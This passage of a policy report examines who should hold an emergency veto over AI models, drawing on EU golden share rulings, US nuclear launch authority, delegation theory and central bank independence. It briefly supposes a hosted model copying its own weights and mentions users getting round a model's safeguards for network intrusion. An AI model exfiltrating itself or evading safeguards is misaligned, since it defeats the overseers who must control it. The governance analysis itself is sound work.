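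Even after its criteria became more precise, Italy extended the power to banking and to buyers from inside the EU, including Italian ones. In April 2025 the government used it to attach conditions to the Italian bank UniCredit's bid for a smaller domestic rival, Banco BPM. One condition required UniCredit to stop doing business in Russia. That July an administrative court in Rome annulled some of the conditions but upheld the one about Russia, and UniCredit withdrew its bid later that month.

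The Commission's objections have moved much more slowly. It sent Italy a formal notice about the golden power in November 2025, the first step towards a court case, and Italy replied in January 2026. On 1 December 2026 the Commission was still studying the reply, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *UniCredit*. A separate case was also open, in which the Commission argues that the conditions on UniCredit intruded on its own powers and those of the European Central Bank. The News International's *EU commission promises ‘enforcement actions’ against Italy* (2026) overstates the facts in its headline, since the spokesperson it quotes only listed enforcement as one available tool. More than 16 months after UniCredit gave up, neither case had produced a ruling, and a win for the Commission would not bring back the bid.

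### The Belgian test applied to AI

The golden share judgments do not bind the United States. In Europe they protect investors, and the Court reached them without weighing the risk that a minister would miss a danger. A Belgian minister who never read the companies' notices would still have passed the Court's test. The judgments are therefore much better guidance on preventing false alarms than on preventing missed dangers. They also offer little guidance on who should hold a veto. The Court did not object to a minister holding the power in France, Belgium or Italy, but examined the terms on which the minister could use it.

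Those terms make a useful checklist for a veto over AI. The table applies it to the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models and to the Commission's power under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act.

| Question | Belgium's gas veto | June 2026 order | Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does it cover? | Pipelines and other strategic assets | Two models, for all foreigners worldwide | A particular model, wholly or partly, in the EU |
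| Who has to act first? | The minister, by objecting | The company, by applying for a licence | The Commission, by requesting a measure |
| What are the criteria? | A threat to energy policy | Two legal grounds, with no technical test | "Where necessary and appropriate" |
| Is there a deadline? | 21 days to object | None | None for a withdrawal to end |
| Must officials give reasons? | Yes, formally | The letter cited the law but no evidence | Yes, the exact grounds |
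| Can a court step in? | Yes, and it can suspend the decision | Only on narrow grounds | Yes, and it can suspend the decision |

The June order would almost certainly have failed if an EU government had issued it against an investor. Its aim was legitimate, since a public tool for breaking into computer networks could threaten a fundamental interest of society. It also covered two named models rather than everything Anthropic made, and the Court accepted in the Belgian case that governments sometimes need to react fast. But the licence requirement did not fit the aim. If the danger was that anyone could get round Fable's safeguards, requiring licences only for foreigners would have left American hackers free to do so, and the order stopped them only because Anthropic had to cut off everyone.

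The order would also have been hard to justify as necessary. Mythos returned to approved organisations two weeks later, which suggests that a narrower order was possible. Officials could answer that they needed those two weeks to vet the organisations, but that would justify only a short order, and Lutnick's had no end date.

Court review was also weak. The 2018 export control law exempts the department's decisions from the general statute that people use to challenge federal agencies. A company can still argue that an order is unconstitutional or goes beyond what the law allows, but it can't get the ordinary court review of whether the decision was reasonable.

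Article 93 does much better on this checklist. The golden share judgments concern national restrictions on capital, so they do not directly govern the Commission's orders about AI models, but the principles of proportionality and legal certainty behind them do. Article 93's weak point is its criteria, because "necessary and appropriate" on its own is about as vague as the French decree's "national interest". The AI Act's definition of systemic risk narrows the phrase somewhat, and the Commission could narrow it further by publishing the kinds of evidence that would lead it to withdraw a model. EU judges would probably insist on precise criteria less firmly than they did with Italy, because they usually give the Commission more leeway on complex technical questions.

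Delay would be a bigger problem for a developer. Four years passed between the Commission's first letter to France about Elf and the judgment. By then, another oil company, TotalFina, had bought Elf. To get a withdrawal suspended before judgment, a developer would have to show that it faced serious and irreparable harm, and EU judges do not normally count lost revenue as irreparable unless the company might not survive.

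## What does nuclear launch authority show about relying on one person?

The EU judges examined the terms of a state's veto and paid little attention to who held it, whereas US law sets few conditions on the use of nuclear weapons and leaves the decision to one person, the president. According to the Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, the president can order a launch without consulting anyone, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. An emergency veto over AI would be more like a power to prevent a launch, because firing a missile corresponds to releasing a model.

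### How an order becomes a launch

Peter Feaver, a political scientist at Duke University, distinguishes cases in which the military wakes the president from cases in which the president wakes the military. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle 2025) follows both kinds of case through the command system.

In the first case, satellites have detected the heat of missile engines. Warning teams in Colorado and Nebraska judge how confident they are that an attack is heading for the United States, and officers add increasingly senior people to a conference call until they reach the president. The head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would probably explain the options. Most of these come from the "black book", a set of prepared strikes in the briefcase that a military aide carries near the president. The president can also ask for a new plan or do nothing.

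To give an order, the president uses a code on a card called the biscuit. The code only proves to the Pentagon command centre that the caller is the president, and does not unlock any weapon. The centre then converts the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters, which it can send within a minute. The message contains the strike plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the missiles. Launch crews open their safes and compare the message with sealed cards. A submarine launch requires four people and about 15 minutes of preparation. Land-based missiles can leave in two minutes, and nobody can recall or disarm a missile in flight.

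Each crew for the land-based missiles has two officers, who must turn their keys at the same moment. This two-person rule stops a single rogue or confused officer from firing. Five crews share a squadron of 50 missiles and two crews are enough to launch them, so stopping an order that reached all five would require four to refuse. They would have little basis for refusing, because officers in an underground bunker do not know why the president gave the order or whether an attack is on its way. Feaver told senators in 2017 that they also presume orders from the proper authority to be legal. The rule therefore helps to confirm that an order is authentic, but not that it is wise. Feaver told PBS that no such rule applies to the president's decision to give the order.

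An order to halt an AI model needs authentication too. A data-centre operator must be able to confirm that it came from the veto holder, or an impostor could shut down software that a hospital relies on. But the operator would be no better able to judge whether the model was dangerous than a missile crew is to judge whether a launch is justified.

Senior officers have more influence when the president calls them and there is no warning of an attack, because they have time to ask questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked whether the circumstances were extreme and vital national interests were at stake. Officers must also refuse an illegal order, but the Congressional Research Service thinks doubts about legality are more likely to change a president's order than to make the military refuse it.

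Greg Weaver, a former official on the military's Joint Staff, is confident that a president could not start a nuclear war on a whim. He worries more about an erratic president during a war, when a huge strike is much easier to justify. For example, he thinks a strike that killed 7 million Russian civilians could be lawful if officials could show it would save 170 million Americans.

The same distinction applies to an AI veto. If testers have reported an attack in progress, the veto holder may have to act before anyone can check much. If the holder asks for a halt and no tester has reported a problem, staff have time to demand evidence, and a law could require them to record it before the order goes out.

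### A power that began as a veto

John F. Kennedy told Denmark's foreign minister in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to decide whether to use nuclear weapons. "History had given him this power," he said. Presidential control began with a halt to the bombing of Japan. In July 1945 the Secretary of War and George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, approved the directive to drop the first atomic bomb on one of four Japanese cities, and further bombs as soon as they were ready. President Truman knew of the plan and let it proceed. On 10 August, the day after the bombing of Nagasaki, Marshall received a memo saying that another bomb would be ready in about a week. He wrote on it that nobody was to use the bomb over Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

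Sole authority began as a rule that nuclear weapons could not be used unless one person, the president, approved first. Truman explained in 1948 that he didn't want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb. This was a practical worry because the bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could detonate it. The National Security Council made presidential control formal policy that September.

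Speed later became the main justification for giving one person this authority. A missile from Russia takes about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that. After the military has detected and assessed the attack, the president may have less than ten minutes to decide. The short time is a good reason to have one person decide, but a general could decide just as fast. The president holds the authority to keep it under civilian control, since voters can hold the president to account.

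The ten-minute limit is also partly a choice. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. A nuclear strike on American soil would still be a catastrophe, but the president would not have to act on a warning that might be false.

Few AI emergencies would leave as little time as a nuclear launch decision. Even in June, officials had a day to consult one another and call Anthropic before Commerce sent its order. A model breaking into other systems might leave them only minutes. The nuclear argument for having one person decide fits that case, but it does not justify letting one person act alone against a flaw that nobody is exploiting yet.

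### Always and never

Feaver calls the basic difficulty the "always/never" problem. Nuclear weapons must always work when a legitimate authority orders their use and never work otherwise. Measures that help meet one requirement tend to make the other harder to meet.

In the 1950s President Eisenhower worried more that nuclear weapons could not be used when needed than that they might be used without authority. The United States had almost no early warning, and a surprise attack might have cut off the president before he could give an order. In April 1956 Eisenhower gave air defence forces advance permission to use nuclear weapons against bombers attacking American territory. Instructions he approved in 1959 let certain commanders respond to a major attack if they could not reach the president in time. Kennedy kept these arrangements, although his adviser McGeorge Bundy warned him in January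 1961 that a subordinate commander who faced a substantial Russian military action and could not reach the president might "start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative".

Another set of standing orders, code-named Furtherance, required commanders to launch a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson revised the orders in October 1968, after every adviser at a meeting about them recommended it.

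Better communications let later presidents take the power back. Since the 1960s, electronic locks called permissive action links have blocked the unauthorised use of American nuclear weapons. The last known advance permission to use them, held by the commander of North American air defence, ended in 1992. Submarine crews were technically able to launch on their own until 1997.

The system still depends on one person being reachable. After a gunman shot President Reagan in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes, and the FBI later recovered his code card from a bin. President Clinton reportedly lost his codes for months. An AI veto held by one person has the same weakness. The obvious remedy is a deputy. Delegation has its usual problems, but a deputy who wrongly halted a model would do far less damage than one of Eisenhower's commanders could have done by wrongly using a nuclear weapon.

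### 1962, 1974 and 2021

Checks on a single decision-maker have sometimes appeared without any formal rule. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to the surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo and was out of contact with Moscow. Vadim Orlov, a signals-intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, ordered the crew to get the torpedo ready, and that Vasily Arkhipov, chief of staff of the submarine group, helped calm him down.

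Other veterans doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. It is also unclear whether the rules required Arkhipov's consent or whether he had the rank and temperament to persuade Savitsky. If Orlov's account is right, a second opinion may have prevented a nuclear attack, but Arkhipov was aboard B-59 partly by luck, since he could have sailed on any of the group's four submarines.

In the months before President Nixon resigned in 1974, his behaviour alarmed the Defense Secretary, James Schlesinger. Schlesinger reportedly told military officials to check with him or the Secretary of State, Henry Kissinger, if Nixon ordered a launch. Neither man had the legal authority to block such an order, so an officer who followed Schlesinger's instruction might have been disobeying the president.

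Near the end of Trump's first term, General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called his Chinese counterpart to say that the United States was not planning an attack. After the assault on the Capitol in January 2021, he told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if a launch order came. Milley later explained to Congress, in a memo that the Congressional Research Service describes, that he belonged to the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command, and that his role was to help authenticate an order and make sure the president was "fully informed". By that account, he was insisting on a consultation that procedure already provided for. He could have slowed a launch by asking questions, but he had no power to refuse one.

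Nobody knows whether either man's precautions would have worked, because no order came. Both depended on officers' willingness to call someone the law did not require them to call. The law professor Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts argue that military disobedience without clear legal backing is an unreliable safeguard and sets a bad constitutional precedent. Any second opinion on an AI veto should therefore be required by law, because an official who checks with a colleague out of private worry can be overruled or dismissed.

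### Proposals for a second signature

The *Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would prohibit federal spending on a first nuclear strike unless a congressional declaration of war expressly authorised it. A first strike is one launched without confirmation that an enemy has already used nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. The bill's sponsors, Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, argue that such a strike is obviously an act of war, and only Congress can declare war. A milder bill from Representative Elissa Slotkin (U.S. Congress, 2022) would have required only that the Defense Secretary notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order without a declaration of war.

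Knight-Boyle replies that the Markey-Lieu bill does not cover a war already under way, when limiting the president's command of the armed forces might be unconstitutional. Presidents also often use force without asking Congress. The Iran war that began in February 2026 supports that objection. In June the House voted 215 to 208 to end the war, but the vote was expected to have no practical effect because Republicans controlled the Senate, according to the Washington Examiner's *In symbolic rebuke of Trump, House votes to end war with Iran* (2026). The next month Trump sent Congress a letter about renewed fighting, which was meant to give the administration another 60 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Senate Democrats block defense policy bill in protest of renewed Iran war*.

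Instead of involving a legislature, Betts and Waxman would have the Defense Secretary certify that an order was valid, meaning it came from the president, and the Attorney General certify that it was legal. Neither certificate would be required during an enemy attack. Representative Scott Peters introduced a similar bill in May 2025 that would require only the Defense Secretary to certify both points. These proposals would add a check on legality at the top of the chain, which is more than the two-person rule provides, though a lawful strike could still be a terrible mistake.

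Knight-Boyle doubts that requiring a second official's approval would work. Officials might argue under time pressure over what counts as an enemy attack, and if the second official were dead or unreachable, the country might be unable to respond. An unelected official would also gain what amounts to a veto over an elected president. However, the president appoints the Defense Secretary, so the check might be weak. These last two objections can't both be fully right about the same official, because a loyal appointee would rarely use the veto, and one who did use it would be the independent check that reformers want.

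William Perry, a former Defense Secretary, and Tom Collina would rather give the president more time by taking land-based missiles off alert and ending the option to launch on a warning. Weaver objects that in a crisis both sides would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whichever finished first would be tempted to strike.

None of these ideas is close to becoming law. The House sent the Markey-Lieu bill to two committees on 23 January 2025, the day it was introduced, and it had gone no further by June 2026. In a poll by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs and the Carnegie Corporation, 61% of Americans were uncomfortable with sole authority, but few members of Congress have signed on to any of the bills.

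Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in May, in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, that the Iran war had increased the risk of an unwise nuclear decision by the president. Around the start of September, Trump ruled out using nuclear weapons against Iran (Nicastro, 2026, *Iran War Day 186*). Campaigners did not find this enough (Common Dreams, 2026, *200+ Global Groups Implore Congress to Prevent Trump Nuclear Attack on Iran*), and Trump could reverse his assurance on his own.

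The Pentagon has been adding to the president's nuclear options. In testimony published in *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026), Elbridge Colby, a senior Pentagon official, described "increasing [nuclear] options available to the President". In November, Markey and Senator Jeff Merkley asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to drop plans for the possible use of smaller "tactical" nuclear weapons, according to *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons* (Wilkins, 2026). Under the Peters bill, Hegseth would be the official required to certify a first strike.

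### Countries where several people must agree

The British prime minister and the French president can each authorise a launch alone. Under India's official policy since 2003, only a Political Council chaired by the prime minister can authorise the use of nuclear weapons. In Pakistan, the decision belongs to a National Command Authority of ministers and military chiefs, which reportedly decides by consensus or, failing that, by majority. In Russia, the defence minister and the chief of the general staff have briefcases like the president's, but outsiders disagree about whether a launch requires their consent.

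None of these countries has ever ordered a nuclear launch, so there is no evidence of how the groups would behave. Outsiders also know little about how much a prime minister or an army chief would dominate the discussion. India has promised not to use nuclear weapons first. A council suits a country that plans to retaliate after an attack better than one that wants to launch before incoming missiles land.

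In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, the United States and Britain promised not to use atomic bombs against anyone else "without each other's consent", and in July 1945 Britain agreed to the bombing of Japan. The agreement lapsed after the war, and Truman then refused to give the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, even a written promise to consult him. A 1958 agreement set up a process for joint decisions but made consultation depend on the "circumstances at the time". A requirement with an exception for urgency will often not apply in an emergency. The FRONTIER Act's rule that the Secretary of Commerce must warn a developer unless there is no time carries the same risk.

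### Starting and stopping

One of Ted Lieu's bills would require Congress to approve a nuclear first strike, while his AI Kill Switch Act would let a single Secretary shut down a model. These positions are consistent because a launch is permanent, and a mistaken one could kill millions of people. A developer can usually restore a model that it hosts on its own servers, as Anthropic restored Fable after 18 days. Requiring several people to agree makes sense before an irreversible act, but when a mistake is temporary, waiting for a second approval may do more harm than the occasional error. The nuclear reformers' reasoning therefore also supports requiring fewer approvals to halt a model.

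The proposals would let one person stop a launch. Betts and Waxman would require certificates from two officials, so either could block a first strike by withholding theirs. Truman did not need anyone's agreement to stop the third bomb.

Automatic rules also look less dangerous when they stop something. Furtherance alarmed Johnson's advisers because it could have turned a mistake into an all-out war. Dumbacher explains that American policy now leaves the decision to use nuclear weapons to humans, not AI. If a developer's monitoring software automatically suspended a hosted model that seemed to be copying its own weights, a false alarm would normally cause only an outage.

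The closest AI equivalent to a nuclear launch is publishing a model's weights, since nobody can call back the copies. A chief executive who can publish them without anyone else's approval has something like the president's sole authority to launch. The argument for requiring a second person's approval is much stronger for publishing weights than for a hosted release, which the company can reverse.

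Halting a model can do lasting harm to the hospitals, network defenders and others who rely on it, and restarting a halted system can be harder than expected. Weaver opposes taking missiles off alert partly because their guidance systems, built to run continuously, often fail to restart after maintenance. A hosted model should restart more reliably.

The more serious objection is that a power to halt is easy to abuse because each use seems minor. A president can't credibly threaten a software company with a nuclear strike, but can threaten to suspend its main product. In June a request was enough to make OpenAI limit a launch. If several officials could each halt a model alone, a company would have to stay on good terms with all of them. Truman's example is not very reassuring, because he had nothing to gain personally by withholding a bomb, while the holder of an AI veto could offer to lift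 a halt in return for favours.

Someone must also have the power to lift the halt. The June order needed one signature, but Fable came back only after several agency heads approved Anthropic's changes, so ending the halt took more agreement than starting it. Hawaii's emergency agency had a similar problem in January 2018, when an employee pushed the wrong button and sent residents a warning of an incoming missile. The agency took 38 minutes to text a correction.

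The official who ordered a halt is a poor choice to decide alone when it ends, because lifting it early may look like admitting a mistake. Lifting a halt on a hosted model is reversible, so the law can make it easy by letting the order lapse unless a second body renews it. If the developer plans to publish the weights, lifting the halt is much more like a nuclear launch, because published weights can't be recalled, and more than one person should have to agree to it.

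## What changes when the holder acts through a removable delegate?

Most holders of a veto delegate it because they are busy, and a president or cabinet secretary will seldom have time to study each case. Eisenhower had a different reason when he gave commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons, which was that they might not be able to reach him. Five months after U.S. Steel issued its golden share, Trump passed the routine use of it to a subordinate. In his *Letter of November 20, 2025*, he told the company's general counsel that William Kimmitt, the Under Secretary of Commerce for International Trade, would exercise his rights of consent. He also appointed David Shapiro, a Commerce Department lawyer, to the government's seat on the board. Unless Trump directs otherwise, both designations last as long as the two men "are employees of the United States Government".

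### What Kimmitt received

Trump tied the power to Kimmitt's federal employment, not to his post. If Kimmitt moved to the Treasury, he would keep the veto, and the next under secretary for international trade would not inherit it. If he left the government, the designation would end and Trump would have to name someone else or decide himself.

Trump can also end the arrangement at any time. He did not commit to giving notice or reasons, and Kimmitt could lose the veto and keep his job. The designation appeared in the Federal Register, but the letter does not require Trump to publish its withdrawal.

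The version of the charter that Spotlight PA quoted requires the written consent of Trump "or President Trump's Designee". If the company's later charter keeps that wording, either signature is enough. Suppose U.S. Steel wants to close a mill. If Kimmitt refuses, the company can still get consent from Trump. If Kimmitt consents first, the company can close the mill even if Trump would have refused. Kimmitt can therefore approve a closure alone but can't block one that Trump approves. If a veto over AI models used the same wording, a delegate could approve the release of a dangerous model alone, but a developer could get around the delegate's refusal by persuading the delegate's boss.

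### Who decides and who knows

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A boss can always overrule a subordinate, but a boss who knows little about the matter may pick something worse by overruling, and so usually approves whatever the better-informed subordinate proposes.

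In their model, a principal (the boss) and an agent (the subordinate) must choose among projects that look identical until someone studies them. For a veto, the projects could be responses to an alarm, such as blocking an AI model, restricting it or ordering a patch. The principal and the agent may favour different projects. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e, and each can raise that probability by working harder.

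If the principal keeps the right to decide, she picks her favourite project when she is informed. If only the agent knows the facts, she approves his proposal. This happens with probability (1 − E) × e, where E is her chance of being informed and e is his. If neither knows, they do nothing. The agent's choice prevails only when the principal is uninformed, so the more she checks, the less reason he has to study. He increases his effort until the burden of a little more would exceed (1 − E)b, where b is his benefit from his favourite project.

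If the holder gives the delegate the right to decide, his incentive to study changes from (1 − E)b to (1 − βE)b, where β is the fraction of b that he can expect from her favourite project. Unless β is 1, this is an increase, so he studies harder. She studies less, because he can now ignore what she finds.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose the principal and the agent each value their own favourite option at 1 and the other's at 0.6. The principal's effort E lowers its payoff by E², and the agent's effort e lowers its payoff by 0.625e².

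| | Principal keeps the right to decide | Principal gives it to the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the principal learns the facts | 34% | 13% |
| Chance that the agent learns the facts | 53% | 74% |
| Principal's expected gain, after the cost of her effort | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| The same gain if the agent's favourite is worth only 0.4 to her | 0.35 | 0.31 |

In the third row, the principal does better by delegating because the agent's extra knowledge outweighs her loss of control. In the last row, their interests differ more, and she does better by keeping the decision.

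Aghion and Tirole's model assumes that doing nothing gives both the principal and the agent a payoff of zero. That assumption needs correcting before anyone applies the model to dangerous AI. If a developer may release an AI system unless someone objects, two uninformed officials who do nothing could allow a catastrophe.

In this model, delegating the right to decide means giving it away irrevocably. Kimmitt has no such right, so Trump still has the formal authority. Kimmitt can have real authority, but only while Trump pays little attention. Aghion and Tirole also describe an intermediate case, "contingent delegation", in which taking a decision back is possible but difficult, so the principal does it only when the stakes justify the effort. Congress can remove a president, for instance, but only by impeachment. Trump could take back the U.S. Steel veto by writing one more letter.

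A principal who is busy or in a hurry loses control even without formally transferring it. In the model, the principal checks less carefully when a decision will lose its value sooner. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security, who could only advise, might therefore decide most emergencies in practice, since the Secretary of Commerce is also responsible for trade, the census and the weather service. Outsiders with information can gain influence in the same way. In June 2026, Amazon raised the first alarm about Fable, although it had no formal say.

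Subordinates may also withhold early information. Aghion and Tirole find that an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's may do this because a better-informed principal is more likely to overrule him. An AI tester who expects the Secretary to side with the developer might wait for a complete case before raising a concern, and that delay could be harmful in an emergency.

### October 1973

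Richard Nixon was able to dismiss a protected subordinate, but doing so damaged him politically. In May 1973 his Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, appointed Archibald Cox as special prosecutor to investigate the Watergate break-in and any White House involvement. A Justice Department regulation allowed Cox's removal only for "extraordinary improprieties on his part". That autumn Cox insisted that the White House obey a court order, and Nixon told Richardson to dismiss Cox.

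On Saturday 20 October, Richardson resigned rather than dismiss Cox. His deputy also refused and lost his job. Robert Bork, the next in line, became Acting Attorney General and discharged Cox by letter "as instructed by the President". Newspapers called it the Saturday Night Massacre. The refusals did not save Cox, because the power to dismiss him passed each time to the next official, and Nixon needed only one who would comply.

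Twenty-five days after the dismissal, federal trial judge Gesell (1973) held in *Nader v. Bork* that it was illegal because a department must obey its own regulation while that regulation is in force. Bork had cancelled the regulation three days after the dismissal, and the department reissued it in almost identical form less than three weeks later. Gesell called this "simply a ruse". He also held that the assurances senators had obtained about Cox's independence before confirming Richardson had no legal effect.

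Cox did not get his job back. He had not asked for it, and a new prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, had already replaced him. But the firing hurt Nixon badly. Members of Congress introduced impeachment resolutions, and the regulation protecting Jaworski was stricter than Cox's. Even for an extraordinary impropriety, the president could not remove him without a consensus among certain congressional leaders.

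An AI delegate would need faster protection than Cox had. Jaworski could resume the Watergate investigation where Cox had left it. But if a president dismissed a delegate who was blocking the release of an open-weight model, and the replacement let the developer publish the weights the next day, a court ruling 25 days later could not undo the release.

### March 2019

In the Boeing 737 MAX case, the subordinate had the formal authority, because federal law lets the head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issue orders that take effect immediately in an aviation emergency. Two 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killed 346 people. On 12 March the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, said there was no basis for grounding the aircraft, although the EU had suspended 737 MAX flights that day.

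The next afternoon, Trump announced the grounding himself at the start of a briefing about drug trafficking. He told reporters that the FAA would give details in about 45 minutes and added, "We didn't have to make this decision today" (Trump 2019, *Remarks in a Briefing on Drug Trafficking at the Mexico-U.S. Border*).

It is hard to tell who decided to ground the 737 Max. Elwell signed the order, FAA's *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), and cited new evidence from the wreckage and refined satellite tracking that suggested similarities between the crashes. An official told CNN, in *Trump administration grounds Boeing 737 Max planes* (2019), that public pressure had made Trump eager to act, but that the satellite data had settled the matter. White House adviser Larry Kudrow credited the Transportation Secretary, Elaine Chao. According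 to a Washington Post report summarised in The Week's *The White House is downplaying Trump's active role*, the White House steered attention back to the FAA once critics asked whether Trump should have been so involved. The new data and the heaviest pressure arrived on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate.

A 2023 report by the Transportation Department's inspector general found that engineers in the FAA's Seattle office had recommended grounding the aircraft while the investigation continued, according to Wallace, a CNN reporter. Senior officials waited for more detailed data, partly because other evidence suggested that the crashes were unrelated. The inspector general also found that the FAA's steps after the accidents were in line with its usual process for assessing risk, according to HSToday.

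Aghion and Tirole's model doesn't capture the FAA engineers' experience because it assumes a person knows either all the facts or none. The engineers and their managers drew different conclusions from incomplete evidence, and the managers saw no reason to defer to the engineers. A law that relies on an expert delegate should therefore specify whether the delegate can act on a reasonable suspicion or must wait for firmer data.

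Elwell was also in a weak position to resist the White House. He had been acting head for more than a year, and Trump was reportedly about to nominate someone else. There is no evidence that this changed his judgement. Boeing also applied pressure. Its chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, phoned Trump on 12 March to say that the aircraft was safe, and hours later the FAA repeated its confidence in it.

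### Making a delegation hold

A law can protect a delegate by making the delegation harder to take back. The simplest step is a fixed term, because a delegate who expects to keep the power for several years has more reason to learn the subject. A permanent FAA head has a five-year term, but Elwell was only the acting head and had no such security. Kimmitt has no fixed term either.

A fixed term does little if the holder can still dismiss the delegate at will, so the law also has to limit the grounds for dismissal. Cox had this protection, but only in a regulation. Gesell wrote that Congress could enact enforceable protections, and a statute would be much harder for an administration to cancel than a regulation. But whether the US Constitution allows such limits for officials who exercise executive power is disputed. A more modest rule would keep a delegate's halt in force for, say, 30 days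 after a dismissal. The president could still remove the delegate, but would gain much less by doing so.

Revocation should take effect only once the government has published it. This protects companies as well as the delegate, since a developer needs to know whether the official who approved its model still had the power to do so. Publication is easy. Trump's letter appeared in the Federal Register five days after he signed it.

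Written reasons make a wrongful dismissal easier to prove. Bork wrote that he was acting on the president's instructions, and the government admitted it had not dismissed Cox for an extraordinary impropriety, so neither side disputed the facts when Gesell ruled. Officials can invent reasons, but a court or congressional committee can check a written reason against other documents.

The delegate should have to give reasons too. Elwell's order contained numbered findings, a commitment to lift the ban once it was no longer necessary, and notice that airlines had 60 days to challenge it in a federal appeals court. Trump's announcement contained none of these and had no legal force.

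### The case for easy revocation

Supporters of easy revocation argue that voters should be able to remove whoever makes a decision this important, and nobody elected Kimmitt or Elwell. A delegate may be too cautious, or may hope for a job at a company whose models are under review, and the president can replace that delegate the same day. The 737 MAX case gives this view some support, because the elected president was more willing to act than the head of the FAA, which waited for better data while dozens of countries grounded the aircraft. In the worked example, the principal also does better by keeping control when the agent's interests differ greatly from hers.

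The argument is weaker for a president in a second term, who cannot run again, because voters can punish only the president's party. The argument also assumes that voters know who made the decision. In 1973 they did, because Richardson resigned in public and Bork named the president in his letter. In 2019 the White House gave credit to Trump, Chao and the FAA in turn.

Published revocations and written reasons would help voters hold a president to account, and supporters of easy revocation have little reason to oppose them. Those supporters have more reason to oppose fixed terms and limits on dismissal, which could leave a bad delegate in place for years. One way to reduce that conflict is to let the president or Secretary overrule the delegate in a particular case, in writing and under their own name, while the delegate stays in post. A president who wanted a model released would then have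 to sign the release instead of finding a delegate willing to do it.

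## What does central bank independence show about insulated bodies?

Kimmitt can exercise Trump's veto over U.S. Steel only while Trump lets him. Central bankers, who set interest rates and control how much money a country issues, usually have much stronger protection. Many serve fixed terms, and in many countries ministers cannot dismiss them over a decision or tell them what to decide. Economists have compared independent and politically controlled central banks since the 1980s, so there is far more evidence about this kind of insulation than about golden shares or nuclear launch codes.

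### Why governments gave up control of money

Employers and workers agree wages months or years ahead, based on how fast they expect prices to rise. If the central bank then creates more inflation than they expected, labour becomes cheaper in real terms, so firms hire more people and the economy grows faster for a while. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of the government's debts. Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, calculated that one extra percentage point of inflation would have cut the real value of US public debt by about $10 billion in 1981. Politicians would like both effects shortly before an election.

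Barro and Gordon's model shows why this does not work for long. Call inflation π and the inflation that people expected πe. The government's payoff in a given year is

b(π − πe) − (a/2)π²

where b is the value of one point of surprise inflation and a measures how much inflation hurts. Because of the squared term, each extra point hurts more than the one before. By the time the government chooses π, people have already built πe into their contracts. Raising π slightly then brings a benefit of b and a cost of aπ, so the government keeps going until the two are equal, at π = b/a. But people can work this out too, and they expect b/a from the start. The surprise disappears, and the government gets the inflation without the benefit.

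The table uses b = 2 and a = 1.

| Situation | Inflation people expect | Actual inflation | Payoff to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| The government promises zero inflation and keeps its word | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| People believe the promise and the government breaks it | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nobody believes the promise | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| An official with a = 4 decides instead | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.125 |

In Barro and Gordon's model, the government wants exactly what the public wants, so its trouble keeping inflation low does not depend on politicians being selfish. The government would gain so much by breaking a promise of low inflation that nobody believes the promise. Handing the choice of inflation rate to an official who dislikes inflation four times as much as the public does brings inflation in the model down from 2 to 0.5.

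A government that cares about its reputation might keep its promise anyway. Suppose that if it breaks the promise, people stop trusting it for a year and expect inflation of 2. The lowest inflation it can credibly promise is then (b/a) × (1 − q)/(1 + q), where q is the weight it gives next year relative to this year. If q is 0.9, that is about 0.1. If q is 0.5, perhaps because an election is close, it is 0.67. This is a reason to give the decision to someone whose term will outlast the election.

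Barro and Gordon saw their model as a case for binding rules. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, point out that a technical institute could apply a fixed rule without being independent. Independence becomes important when someone has to use judgement. Likewise, if Congress could write a complete test for dangerous AI models, a laboratory could run it and nobody would need to hold a veto.

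### The cost of a strict official

In *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, Rogoff (1985) argued that society can gain by appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than the public does. But such a banker does too little when a shock hits the economy.

In the same formula, suppose b is 1 in a good year and 3 in a bad one, when high unemployment makes a boost worth more. The two are equally likely, and people sign their contracts before they know which kind of year it will be. In a bad year, a government with a = 1 chooses inflation of 3 when people expected 2, which gives the economy a boost of one point. An official with a = 4 chooses 0.75 when people expected 0.5, a boost of only a quarter of a point.

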